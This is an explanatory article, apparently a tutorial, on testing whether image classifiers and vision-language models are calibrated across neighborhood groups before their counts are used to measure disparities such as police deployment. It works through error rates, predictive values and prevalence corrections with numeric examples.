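# Checking whether an image classifier is calibrated across demographic groups before using it to measure disparities

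## How an image classifier measures a disparity, and how its errors distort the result

An image classifier is a program that sorts photographs by whether they show some object or condition, such as a police car, a surveillance camera or a flooded road. Researchers run classifiers over very large collections of street photographs to measure things that lack good public records. For example, Franchi, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues searched almost 25 million photographs of New York City for police vehicles, because American police forces release little information about where they deploy officers (*Detecting disparities in police deployments using dashcam data*, 2023).

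Researchers usually do such work to compare groups, for example to find out whether residents of poorer neighborhoods see more police cars than residents of richer ones. The prevalence in each group is the share of its images that truly contain the object, and the disparity is the difference or ratio between two groups' prevalences. Nobody can look through 25 million photographs by eye, so researchers rely on the classifier's output, which contains mistakes. If the classifier makes more mistakes, or different kinds of mistakes, on one group's photographs, it can produce an apparent gap between groups that see the object equally often, or hide a gap that exists. Checking whether a classifier is calibrated across groups means testing whether images with the same classifier output are equally likely to contain the object in every group.

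The groups are usually groups of places. Street photographs don't record residents' race or income, so researchers take these from the census. *Surveilling Surveillance* (Sheng, Yao and Goel, 2021) matched each street image to the minority share of the surrounding census block group.

### From photographs to a measured gap

The researcher first collects images, each with a location. The classifier then gives every image a score, usually between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the image looks like one that contains the object. The researcher chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags any image that scores above it as containing the object. The researcher then divides the number of flagged images in each group by the total number of images in that group, and compares the two flagged rates. A lower threshold catches more of the real objects but also produces more false alarms.

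Computer scientists call this method "classify and count". It combines classification, where the goal is to label each item correctly, with prevalence estimation, where the goal is an accurate total. A classifier can be good at labelling individual items and still give a poor total. In *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025) distinguish the two tasks and warn that simple counting can give a figure well above or below the true prevalence.

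Public health and urban researchers currently use this method. For *Changes in the Neighborhood Built Environment and Chronic Health Conditions in Washington*, researchers used neural networks to extract street features from 434,115 Google Street View images, then summarized the features by census tract. Many newer projects skip the training and put a question in ordinary language to a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text. Franchi, Garg and colleagues (2025) found flooded streets this way in *Bayesian Modeling of Zero-Shot Classifications for Urban Flood Detection*. Torneiro, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 studies in the area in *Towards General Urban Monitoring with Vision-Language Models*. *From Street View Imagery to Street Quality Indicators* (2026) describes a framework for rating streets wherever Google Street View has pictures.

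A model that answers a question may return only yes or no, without a score. Researchers count these answers in the same way, and errors have the same effect on the result.

### Truth against output

In this invented example, a researcher has 100,000 images from one group, group A, and knows that exactly 2,000 of them contain a police car. In practice, only a small sample has ground-truth labels (the answers that the researcher treats as correct, usually from human annotators), but complete counts make the definitions easier to understand.

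| | Contains a police car | Contains none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 196 | 1,796 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 97,804 | 98,204 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Five quantities follow from these counts.

| Quantity | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of images that truly contain the object | 2,000 / 100,000 | 2% |
| Precision | Share of flagged images that truly contain the object | 1,600 / 1,796 | 0.89 |
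| False omission rate | Share of unflagged images that nevertheless contain it | 400 / 98,204 | 0.41% |
| Recall | Share of images containing the object that the classifier flags | 1,600 / 2,000 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | Share of images without the object that the classifier flags | 196 / 98,000 | 0.2% |

Precision and the false omission rate are calculated across the rows of the first table. They give the chance that an image contains a police car, given the classifier's output, and are together called the predictive values. Recall and the false positive rate are calculated down the columns, and give the chance that the classifier flags an image, given whether it contains a police car. The false positive rate and the miss rate (one minus recall, or 0.20 here) are the error rates. Precision and the false positive rate are easy to mix up because both involve the 196 false alarms, which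 are 11% of the flagged images but only 0.2% of the images without a police car.

Much of the theory comes from medical testing, which uses different names for the same measures. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* uses "sensitivity" for recall, "specificity" for one minus the false positive rate, and "positive predictive value" for precision.

Overall accuracy is of little help here. The classifier in the table is right for 99.4% of the images, but a program that never flagged anything would be right for 98%. The classifier's count of 1,796 is also about 10% below the true count of 2,000.

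### What it means for a score to be calibrated

A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability, so that 60% of images with a score of 0.6 contain the object, 10% of images with a score of 0.1 do, and so on. To check this, the researcher sorts labeled images into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of its images that contain the object. Plotting that share against the average score gives a calibration curve, which follows the diagonal if the score is calibrated.

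The next table gives such a curve for group A and for group B, which is another 100,000 images. Group B also has 2,000 images with a police car, so there is no disparity between the two groups.

| Score range | Average score | Group A: images with a police car | Group B: images with a police car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.0026 | 250 of 97,604 (0.26%) | 520 of 97,904 (0.53%) |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 150 of 600 (25%) | 280 of 700 (40%) |
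| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.60 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.82 | 246 of 300 (82%) | 246 of 300 (82%) |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.95 | 1,234 of 1,296 (95%) | 834 of 896 (93%) |

In group A, the share of images that contain a police car matches the score. In group B, the two match reasonably well at high scores but not at low ones, and images scored around 0.25 contain a police car 40% of the time. Perhaps group B's streets are darker, or have more parked cars that block part of the view, so real police cars there get low scores. Because the same score means different things in the two groups, it is not calibrated across them. Calibration across groups requires the two curves to coincide, whether or not they follow the diagonal. If a score of 0.6 meant a 40% chance of a police car in both groups, it would be a poor estimate of the probability but would still mean the same thing in each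 group.

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier correctly flags 1,200 of group B's 2,000 police cars and raises 196 false alarms, the same number as in group A. Recall is 0.80 in group A but only 0.60 in group B. When scores are reduced to yes or no, calibration across groups means equal predictive values, and these also differ. Precision is 0.89 in group A and 0.86 in group B, while the false omission rate is 0.41% in group A and nearly double that, 0.81%, in group B.

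Some researchers add up the scores instead of applying a threshold. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) calibrates the scores and then adds them up to estimate how many of the online workers' summaries came from a language model. This method relies on the scores being calibrated in each group. In the table above, the scores in group A add up to about 2,000, which is correct, but those in group B add up to about 1,650, which is too low.

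### The flagged rate

A simple formula connects the flagged rate, which the researcher sees, to the prevalence, which the researcher wants. Flagged images come from two sources. Some contain the object, and their share of all images is the prevalence multiplied by recall. Others do not, and their share is what remains after the prevalence, multiplied by the false positive rate. Adding the two gives:

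flagged rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

For group A this is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.002 = 0.016 + 0.00196, or 1.80%, which matches the 1,796 flagged images in the table. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula for medical tests from the law of total probability, and *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) gives the same formula for classifiers. One family of corrections for classifier error starts by solving this formula for prevalence.

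The flagged rate equals the prevalence only when the classifier misses as many objects as it raises false alarms. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) traces the bias of classify and count to the difference between these two numbers and concludes that the method is rarely unbiased. A threshold chosen to make the errors cancel does so at only one prevalence. With a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.41%, for example, they cancel when 2% of images contain the object. The same classifier flags 1.2% of images in a neighborhood where the prevalence is 1%, and 3.6% where it is 4%. The measured ratio between those neighborhoods is 3 when the true ratio is 4, even though the classifier's error rates are identical in both.

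Equal error rates do at least leave the direction of a gap intact. If recall and the false positive rate are the same in both groups, subtracting one flagged rate from the other gives:

difference in flagged rates = difference in prevalence × (recall − false positive rate)

If a classifier has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.2% for both groups, the measured difference between them is about 80% of the true one, and it is zero when the true difference is zero. If the error rates differ between groups, the measured difference can be nonzero even when the true difference is zero.

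### How unequal errors create a gap

The table shows two pairs of groups, with counts per 100,000 images. The two groups in each pair have the same prevalence, so the correct ratio is 1.

| | Prevalence | Recall | False positive rate | Objects found | False alarms | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal recall, group A | 2% | 0.80 | 0.2% | 1,600 | 196 | 1.80% |
| Unequal recall, group B | 2% | 0.60 | 0.2% | 1,200 | 196 | 1.40% |
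| Unequal false positives, group A | 1% | 0.80 | 0.2% | 800 | 198 | 1.00% |
| Unequal false positives, group B | 1% | 0.80 | 0.6% | 800 | 594 | 1.39% |

In the first pair, taken from the calibration table, the classifier misses more police cars in group B, so group A appears to see 1.29 times as many. In the second pair, the classifier finds police cars equally well in both groups but raises more false alarms in group B, which now appears to see 1.40 times as many as group A. A plausible cause of the extra false alarms is an object that looks like the target and is more common in one kind of neighborhood. Sheng and colleagues found that their camera detector sometimes mistook parking meters and street lamps for surveillance cameras, and neither object is spread evenly across a city.

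The false positive rates in the second pair differ by only 0.4 of a percentage point, but this distorts the measured disparity more than the 20-point difference in recall in the first pair. It is also easier to miss. Few researchers would overlook the difference in recall, but an annotator who checked 1,000 images without police cars from each group would expect to find only two false positives in one group and six in the other.

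### Why rare objects make false positives so costly

This happens because the formula weights recall by the share of images that contain the object and the false positive rate by the share that don't. At a prevalence of 1%, 99 images lack the object for each one that contains it, so a change of one percentage point in the false positive rate moves the flagged rate as much as a change of 99 percentage points in recall. The next table keeps recall at 0.80 and the two groups' false positive rates at 0.2% and 0.6%, and changes only the prevalence, which is always the same in both groups.

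| Prevalence in both groups | Flagged rate, group A | Flagged rate, group B | False ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.16% | 16.48% | 1.02 |
| 10% | 8.18% | 8.54% | 1.04 |
| 1% | 1.00% | 1.39% | 1.40 |
| 0.1% | 0.28% | 0.68% | 2.43 |

A researcher could ignore this difference in false positives when measuring something as common as trees, but for something that appears in one photograph out of a thousand, the difference would make one group seem to see more than twice as much of it as the other.

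Medical researchers met the same problem early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when a survey in Santa Clara County, California, tested residents for antibodies. About 1.5% of the tests were positive. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) reports that the test's false positive rate in validation data was 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 1.7%. At a rate of 0.5%, roughly a third of the survey's positive results would be false. At 1.7%, the expected number of false positives would exceed the total number of positives the survey found. When *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) accounts for this uncertainty, the estimated distribution of prevalence has a second peak at zero.

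A classifier can have high precision on a dataset where the object is common and still produce mostly false alarms where the object is rare. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) reports a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.74 for a vision-language model that received no training for the task. But flood pictures outnumbered the others by 2.6 to 1 in that dataset, which implies a false positive rate of about 4%. On a set of street images in which 1% show flooding, a model with the same error rates would have a precision of roughly 0.16. About five out of six flagged images would be false alarms, which could account for most of any measured difference between neighborhoods.

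### How unequal errors hide a gap

Errors can also hide or reverse a real disparity. Suppose 2% of group B's images and 1.5% of group A's contain a police car, so group B sees a third more of them. Recall is again 0.60 in group B and 0.80 in group A, and the false positive rate is 0.2% in both. Per 100,000 images, the classifier detects 1,200 of group B's 2,000 police cars and 1,200 of group A's 1,500. Adding about 200 false positives in each group brings both flagged rates to 1.40%, so the measured disparity is zero. If recall in group B were 0.50 instead, its flagged rate would be 1.20%, and group A would appear to see more police cars than group B.

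This pattern is especially worrying when the conditions that make an object common also make it hard to recognize. For instance, heavy traffic might bring more police cars and also block the camera's view of them.

Measurement error can also shrink a gap when the outcome is a scale instead of a yes or no. *From Pixels to Urban Policy-Intelligence* (Howell, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines neighborhoods in Phoenix, Arizona, that were redlined, meaning that lenders denied mortgages there because government maps of the 1930s had marked the areas as hazardous. In census survey data, poverty was 0.64 standard deviations higher in redlined neighborhoods than in comparison neighborhoods. The researchers then estimated poverty from street images. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations with a conventional model that sorts pixels into categories such as road, building and tree, and 0.58 with GPT-4o,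 a vision-language model from OpenAI that was not trained for this task. Howell and colleagues suggest that pixel counts miss much of what marks a poor street, such as disrepair and neglected infrastructure. Their result does not establish that the pixel model erred more in redlined areas than elsewhere, because a measure that tracks poverty only loosely in every neighborhood would also shrink the gap, much as equal error rates do in the formula above.

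There is some reason to expect a classifier's errors to differ between places, though this has to be tested for each classifier. *CityLens* (2025), which tests how well vision-language models infer social and economic conditions from images of 17 cities, reports noticeable differences in performance between cities.

The flagged counts alone are not enough to tell whether a disparity comes from a difference in prevalence or in recall. Flagged rates of 1.80% and 1.40% can arise when prevalence is 2% in both groups and recall is 0.80 in one and 0.60 in the other, or when recall is 0.80 in both groups and prevalence is 2% in one and 1.5% in the other. More photographs would make both rates more precise but would not separate the two explanations. To separate them, someone has to look at images from each group and record what is in them.

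## Equal predictive values or equal error rates: which one the estimate needs

Once annotators have labeled images from each group, a researcher can compare the classifier's performance across groups. A classifier can perform equally well in both groups by one measure and unequally by another. The two requirements that matter most for measuring a disparity are equal predictive values and equal error rates. An imperfect classifier can't meet both when one group truly sees more of the object than the other, so the researcher has to know which one the estimate relies on.

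### What "calibrated across groups" means

For scores, calibration across two groups means that this equation holds for every score s:

P(object | score s, group A) = P(object | score s, group B)

P(object | ...) is the chance that an image contains the object, given what follows the bar. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this definition for scores that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a stricter one, which also requires the score to equal that chance. A researcher who wants to add up scores needs the stricter version, or has to convert the scores into probabilities first.

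For yes/no outputs, both predictive values have to match across groups. Equal precision, which Chouldechova calls "predictive parity", isn't enough on its own for measuring a disparity. Suppose two groups have equal precision and 98,000 unflagged images each, but the false omission rate is 0.4% in one group and 0.8% in the other. The classifier has missed about 390 objects in the first group and 780 in the second.

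Scores can also be calibrated across groups even when the yes/no outputs made from them are not. Suppose every flagged image has a score of either 0.6 or 0.95, and both scores are accurate probabilities in both groups. If group A has 200 flagged images at 0.6 and 800 at 0.95, its precision is 0.88. If group B has 600 at 0.6 and 400 at 0.95, its precision is 0.74. The check therefore has to use the same output as the estimate, whether that is the scores or the yes/no outputs.

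### Checks that can pass while the estimate fails

A classifier can be calibrated on all the images without being calibrated within each group. Suppose each group has 1,000 images with a score of 0.6, and 500 of group A's images contain a police car, compared with 700 of group B's. Across both groups, 60% of the images contain one, so the overall calibration curve looks perfect at that score. But adding up the scores gives an estimate of 600 images with police cars for each group, which misses the real difference of 200.

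Equal accuracy doesn't prevent a false disparity either. Suppose two groups have 100,000 images each, and 2,000 images in each group show a police car. In group A the classifier misses 400 of these and raises 196 false alarms, while in group B it misses 196 and raises 400 false alarms. It makes 596 mistakes in each group, so its accuracy is 99.4% in both. But it flags 1,796 images in group A and 2,204 in group B, so group B appears to have 1.23 times as many images with police cars, even though the true counts are equal.

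Computer scientists also often report the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen image with the object scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If some problem with group B's photographs halved all of its scores, the order and the AUC would stay the same. But no image in group B could then score above a threshold of 0.5, so the measured number of police cars there would fall to zero.

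### Why equal predictive values and equal error rates conflict

The conflict became widely known through a dispute about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with rates that far apart, the error rates had to differ if precision was equal.

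The same reasoning applies to photographs. For every false alarm, a classifier correctly flags a certain number of images, and that number depends on how common the object is:

precision / (1 − precision) = [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)] × [recall / false positive rate]

If recall and the false positive rate are the same in both groups, the last part of the formula is also the same, so precision must be higher in the group where the object is more common. Suppose recall is 0.80 and the false positive rate is 0.2% in both groups. If 1% of a group's images contain a police car, every 100,000 images produce 800 correct flags and 198 false alarms, so precision is 0.80. If 2% contain one, they produce 1,600 correct flags and 196 false alarms, and precision rises to 0.89. The false omission rate also rises, from 0.20% to 0.41%.

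Conversely, the formula implies that if precision and recall are both 0.80 in each group, the false positive rate must be 0.20% in a group with 1% prevalence and 0.41% in a group with 2% prevalence.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general result that also covers scores. A classifier can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have the same prevalence or the classifier is perfect. The conditions are that the scores are accurate probabilities within each group, that images with the object have the same average score in both groups, and that images without it do too.

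The proof is short. Let x be the average score of images without the object, and y the average score of images with it. If the scores are accurate probabilities, they add up to the number of objects in each group. For groups with prevalences of 1% and 2%, this gives two equations:

0.99x + 0.01y = 0.01

0.98x + 0.02y = 0.02

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the classifier must be perfect, scoring every image without the object 0 and every image with it 1. If the prevalences were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: if a classifier nearly meets the three conditions, either it is nearly perfect or the prevalences are nearly equal. Their result holds for any classifier, so better training helps only as far as it brings the classifier close to perfect.

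A classifier that recognizes police cars equally well in every group will still differ in precision if police cars are more common in one group, so a difference in precision doesn't necessarily mean the classifier is at fault. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) similarly show, for prediction models in general, that even the best possible model usually performs differently across groups whose data differ. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, they warn against treating unequal performance as proof of unfairness.

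### Two ways to correct the count

Whether a study needs equal predictive values or equal error rates depends on how the researcher corrects the count. Each of the two standard corrections uses one of these pairs of measures.

The predictive-value correction starts from the classifier's output. Every object is in either a flagged image or an unflagged one, so:

prevalence = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × false omission rate

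In the group from the first table, where 1,796 of 100,000 images were flagged, the formula gives 0.01796 × 0.891 + 0.98204 × 0.00407 = 0.016 + 0.004 = 0.02, or 2%, which is correct. Franchi and colleagues used this formula in their police-car study, so they needed equal predictive values.

The error-rate correction starts from the formula for the flagged rate and solves it for prevalence:

prevalence = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

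The top of the fraction removes false alarms, and the bottom scales the result up to account for missed objects. For the same group, this is (0.01796 − 0.002) / (0.80 − 0.002), or 2% again. Rogan and Gladen introduced the formula to medical researchers in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Franchi and colleagues used the same relationship in the statistical model for their later flood study and assumed equal error rates across census areas.

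The error-rate correction can produce a negative prevalence estimate, for example when the false positive rate is 0.2% but the classifier flags only 0.15% of a group's images. Edwards and colleagues explain that this means the error rates don't fit the data, perhaps because they come from a different population. In a small group, it could also happen by chance. The correction fails when recall equals the false positive rate, because the classifier is then no better than guessing.

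A plausible estimate can still be very uncertain if the error rates used to correct it are uncertain. Edwards and colleagues give the example of an HIV survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive. Correcting for the test's errors reduced the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the false positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

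Both corrections give the right answer if the researcher knows the correct values for each group. Because labels are expensive, a researcher may instead pool the test images from all groups, estimate one set of values, and apply it to every group. Pooled precision and a pooled false omission rate are valid only if the predictive values are equal across groups, while pooled recall and a pooled false positive rate are valid only if the error rates are equal. Edwards and colleagues therefore use separate error rates for each group by default and treat pooling as a special case.

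### What happens when pooling is wrong

Suppose two groups have 100,000 images each, and police cars appear in 1% of group A's images and 2% of group B's. The classifier has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.2% in both groups. It flags 998 images in group A and 1,796 in group B, a ratio of 1.80, while the true ratio is 2.

Now the researcher applies the predictive-value correction with pooled values. Of the 2,794 flagged images, 2,400 contain a police car, so pooled precision is 0.859. Of the 197,206 unflagged images, 600 contain one, so the pooled false omission rate is 0.304%. The estimated prevalence is 1.16% in group A and 1.84% in group B, a ratio of 1.59, which is further from the true ratio of 2 than the uncorrected ratio was. The error-rate correction, which suits this case, gives exactly 2.

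The opposite mistake, applying the error-rate correction when the predictive values are equal, makes the disparity look too large. Suppose the classifier has a precision of 0.80 and a false omission rate of 0.2% in both groups, and flags 1% of group A's images and 2% of group B's. With 100,000 images per group, group A has 800 police cars in flagged images and 198 in unflagged ones, while group B has 1,600 and 196. The true prevalences are therefore 0.998% and 1.796%, a ratio of 1.80. The error-rate correction, using the pooled recall of 0.859 and the pooled false positive rate of 0.304%, gives prevalences of 0.81% and 1.98%, a ratio of 2.44.

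The next table adds a case from the previous section in which neither assumption holds. Both groups have a prevalence of 2%, but recall is 0.80 in one and 0.60 in the other.

| What is equal across groups | True ratio | Ratio of flagged rates | Predictive-value correction, pooled | Error-rate correction, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| Predictive values | 1.80 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2.44 |
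| Neither | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.19 | 1.33 |

With pooled values, the predictive-value correction multiplies the difference in flagged rates between groups by (precision − false omission rate), and the error-rate correction divides it by (recall − false positive rate). Both numbers are less than 1 for an imperfect classifier, so the first correction always shrinks the difference and the second always enlarges it. Neither can reduce a nonzero difference to zero, so pooled values can't remove a gap that comes entirely from unequal recall.

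*Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when a statistical agency measures a classifier's errors in one month and uses them to correct its counts in a later month. If prevalence has changed but the error rates haven't, the predictive-value correction biases the new estimate toward the old prevalence. This bias is proportional to the change in prevalence. Labeling more data doesn't reduce it, but does reduce the bias of the error-rate correction.

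The formula from Meertens and colleagues also works for groups if the pooled sample takes the place of the earlier month. By this formula, the predictive-value correction in the police-car example loses about 32% of the difference in prevalence between the groups. Meertens and colleagues also give a minimum for the loss. For example, if a classifier is right for at most 90% of images with the object and at most 90% of images without it, the correction loses at least 36% of the difference.

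The bias is especially large for groups where the object is rare. With pooled values, the predictive-value correction cannot give a prevalence below the pooled false omission rate, because it assumes every group's unflagged images contain the same share of missed objects. In the police-car example, that minimum is 0.304%. If a third neighborhood with the same error rates had a police car in 0.05% of its images, the correction would estimate about 0.5%, ten times the true prevalence.

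The predictive-value correction can still be the better method. Meertens and colleagues cite a proof that it has a lower average squared error than the error-rate correction when the test images are a random sample of the population the researcher wants to measure. It becomes unreliable when the researcher applies its values to a population with a different prevalence, as happens when they use pooled values for separate groups.

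### Which assumption suits an object in a photograph

The two corrections correspond to two kinds of difference between populations, which statisticians call label shift and covariate shift. Under label shift, the object is more common in one group, but photographs that contain it look the same in both groups, and so do photographs that don't. The classifier then flags the same share of each kind of photograph in both groups, so its error rates are equal. Under covariate shift, the groups have different mixes of photographs, but any particular photograph has the same chance of a positive label in either group. This is the natural setting for equal predictive values, although it doesn't guarantee them.

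One way to choose between them is to ask whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) compares two questions about online product reviews. Whether the reviewer recommends the product is an opinion that determines the words of the review, which suggests label shift, while whether other people find the review helpful is a judgment that depends on those words, which suggests covariate shift. Street photographs allow both kinds of question. A police car causes the pixels that show it, but a viewer's judgment of whether a street looks safe depends on the photograph. Meertens and colleagues apply the same logic to maps made from aerial images, where the object on the ground determines the pixels.

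For a physical object, then, equal error rates are the more natural starting point. Pfohl and colleagues also provide a technical reason to prefer them. They worked out which equalities follow from different causal structures for the best possible model, one that gives the true probability that the object is present based on everything the model receives. The table shows their results for a model that receives only the image.

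| Kind of shift | How the groups differ | Scores calibrated across groups | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Different mixes of images, but the same image means the same chance of the object | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Outcome shift | Same mix of images, but the same image means a different chance of the object | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Label shift | Different prevalence, but images with the object look alike, as do images without it | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed |
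| Presentation shift | Same prevalence, but images with or without the object look different | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Under label shift, any model that doesn't use group membership is guaranteed to have equal error rates across groups, even if the model is bad. Under covariate shift, only the best possible model is guaranteed to be calibrated across groups, and real classifiers fall short of that. Wu and Resnick explain that an ordinary classifier may not be calibrated across groups even under covariate shift, because it gives the same score to many different images and the groups may have different mixes of them. Among images with a score of 0.6, for example, one group might have mostly half-hidden police cars and the other mostly white SUVs.

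Ground-truth labels don't fully fit the causal story, because annotators usually see only the photograph. If a truck completely hides a police car, they label the photograph "no police car". The label then depends on the image, as it does under covariate shift, and annotators who follow the same rules should give the same photograph the same label in any neighborhood. Predictive values can still differ between neighborhoods, though, because different images can have the same score.

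The label-shift assumption is also an idealization. It requires photographs without police cars to look the same in both groups, and a commercial avenue doesn't look like a suburban street. The error-rate correction is less demanding, since it needs the classifier to flag the same share of these photographs in each group. Background differences that don't affect the classifier are harmless, but having more parked cars that resemble police cars in one group can make those shares differ. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, note that the label-shift condition is hard to meet or verify in practice. They tested six ways of estimating prevalence, including the error-rate correction, on datasets with several kinds of shift, and found none that was robust to all of them.

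Researchers in medical imaging have studied these problems in more detail. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives an example of presentation shift, in which members of one group tend to be diagnosed later, so the same disease looks more severe on their chest X-rays. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) distinguishes changes in how a disease appears in the body from changes in how the image is made, such as a different scanner or resolution. Street photographs can differ in both ways. Police might use different vehicles in different areas, and pictures from one area might be darker or taken with worse cameras.

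According to *No Fair Lunch* (2023), a disease is not guaranteed to be equally predictable in every group under these conditions. The same should be true of objects on a street. If police cars are harder to see in one neighborhood, even an excellent classifier will miss more of them there, and both corrections will fail if they use pooled values, as they did in the last row of the earlier table.

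The classifier's training can also affect whether equal predictive values or equal error rates are closer to the truth. Pfohl and colleagues show that if images reveal which group they come from, the best possible model behaves as if it were given the group as an input, and its scores are calibrated across groups whatever the causal structure. A classifier trained on many photographs from one city might learn that police cars are more common on streets that look like Midtown Manhattan, and give ambiguous images from such streets a higher score. This would make its predictive values more similar across groups but its error rates less similar. A general-purpose vision-language model that wasn't trained on local images has less opportunity to learn this, so equal error rates may be a safer assumption for it.

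The data alone can't settle which causal story is correct. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) points out that one can always construct opposing causal models that fit the same dataset equally well but imply that different measures are appropriate. The appropriate measure can also depend on what is being predicted, even for the same people. When Pfohl and colleagues analyzed US census data, the groups' other recorded characteristics better explained differences in performance between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted enrollment in public health insurance. So a researcher can't assume that what held for police cars will hold for floods, even with photographs from the same cameras. With enough labels from each group, though, the researcher can still measure whether predictive values or error rates are equal.

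### How much a wrong assumption costs

Wu and Resnick used simulations to test how much the wrong assumption harms prevalence estimates. They created pairs of datasets with 20,000 items each, drew up to 2,000 labeled items from one dataset, and used them to estimate prevalence in the other. In half of the simulations, items with the same true label had the same score distribution in both datasets, as under label shift. In the rest, items with the same score had the same chance of a positive label in both datasets.

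They then compared two methods that use the scores without a threshold. The mixture method, which is related to the error-rate correction, assumes that the score distributions for positive and negative items are the same in both datasets. It finds the mix of the two distributions that best matches the scores in the new dataset. The calibrated-score method, which is related to the predictive-value correction, uses the calibration curve from the labeled dataset to convert each score into a probability, then averages the probabilities.

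Each simulation used either a strong classifier or a weak one. In the label-shift simulations, negative items had an average score of about 0.29 with either classifier, while positive items averaged about 0.83 with the strong classifier and 0.54 with the weak one.

| What stayed the same | Classifier | Prevalence in labeled dataset | True prevalence in new dataset | Mixture method | Calibrated-score method |
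|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for each true label | Strong | 20.0% | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Scores for each true label | Weak | 20.0% | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Meaning of each score | Strong | 23.1% | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Meaning of each score | Weak | 31.2% | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gave nearly correct estimates when the assumption was right. When the assumption was wrong, the strong classifier was off by 3 to 7 percentage points, and the weak classifier's estimates were useless. In one case, the calibrated-score method detected only about a tenth of a 40-point increase in prevalence. In another, the mixture method estimated an increase of nearly 67 points when the true increase was about two. The errors went in the same directions as in the police-car example, where the predictive-value correction made the disparity too small and the error-rate correction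 made it too large.

A better classifier would also reduce the error in that example. If recall were 0.95 instead of 0.80, and the false positive rate 0.05% instead of 0.2%, the predictive-value correction with pooled values would give a ratio of 1.88 instead of 1.59. That is much closer to the true ratio of 2, although the assumption of equal predictive values would still be wrong. The choice of correction therefore matters even for a classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.2%.

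The choice can reverse a comparison. Wu and Resnick also estimated how many comments on news stories were toxic on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube in each week of 2022, using about 3,500 labeled comments from August 2021. Toward the end of the year, the mixture method gave a lower estimate for Twitter than for Reddit, while the calibrated-score method gave a higher one. The difference between the two methods was much larger than the uncertainty from sampling, so labeling more of the 2021 comments would have done little to resolve it.

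They suggest repeating the analysis with a second, independent classifier. If one method gives similar results with both classifiers and the other doesn't, the assumption behind the consistent method is more plausible. This is only a partial safeguard for street photographs, because both classifiers might make the same mistakes on dark or crowded streets.

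## Why the test images must be a random held-out sample

Both corrections in the previous section, and any comparison of a classifier's performance between groups, rely on numbers measured on labeled images. Those numbers depend on which images the annotators label. The images need to be held-out, meaning that nobody used them to train or adjust the classifier, and random, meaning that they were drawn at random from the photographs under study. A test set can meet one requirement but not the other. For example, new photographs taken outside police stations are held-out but not random.

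### Optimism from reused images

Classifiers usually perform better on their training images than on new ones, because training adjusts the classifier to fit those images. Precision measured on training images therefore tends to be too high, and the false omission rate too low. The effect can also differ between groups. If some training images are in the test set and most of them come from group A, the classifier may appear to perform better on group A than on group B even when it performs equally well on new images from both.

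Choosing between versions of a classifier has a similar effect, even for a vision-language model that needs no training. Suppose a researcher tries 20 wordings of a question, each with a true precision of 0.80, and checks 100 flagged images for each. The measured precision then has a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of 0.04. If these errors are independent, the highest measured precision will be about 0.87 on average, but that wording's precision on new images will still be 0.80. Choosing a threshold causes the same problem. Researchers therefore usually divide their labeled images into a training set, a validation set for choosing the model and threshold, and a test set that they use only at the end.

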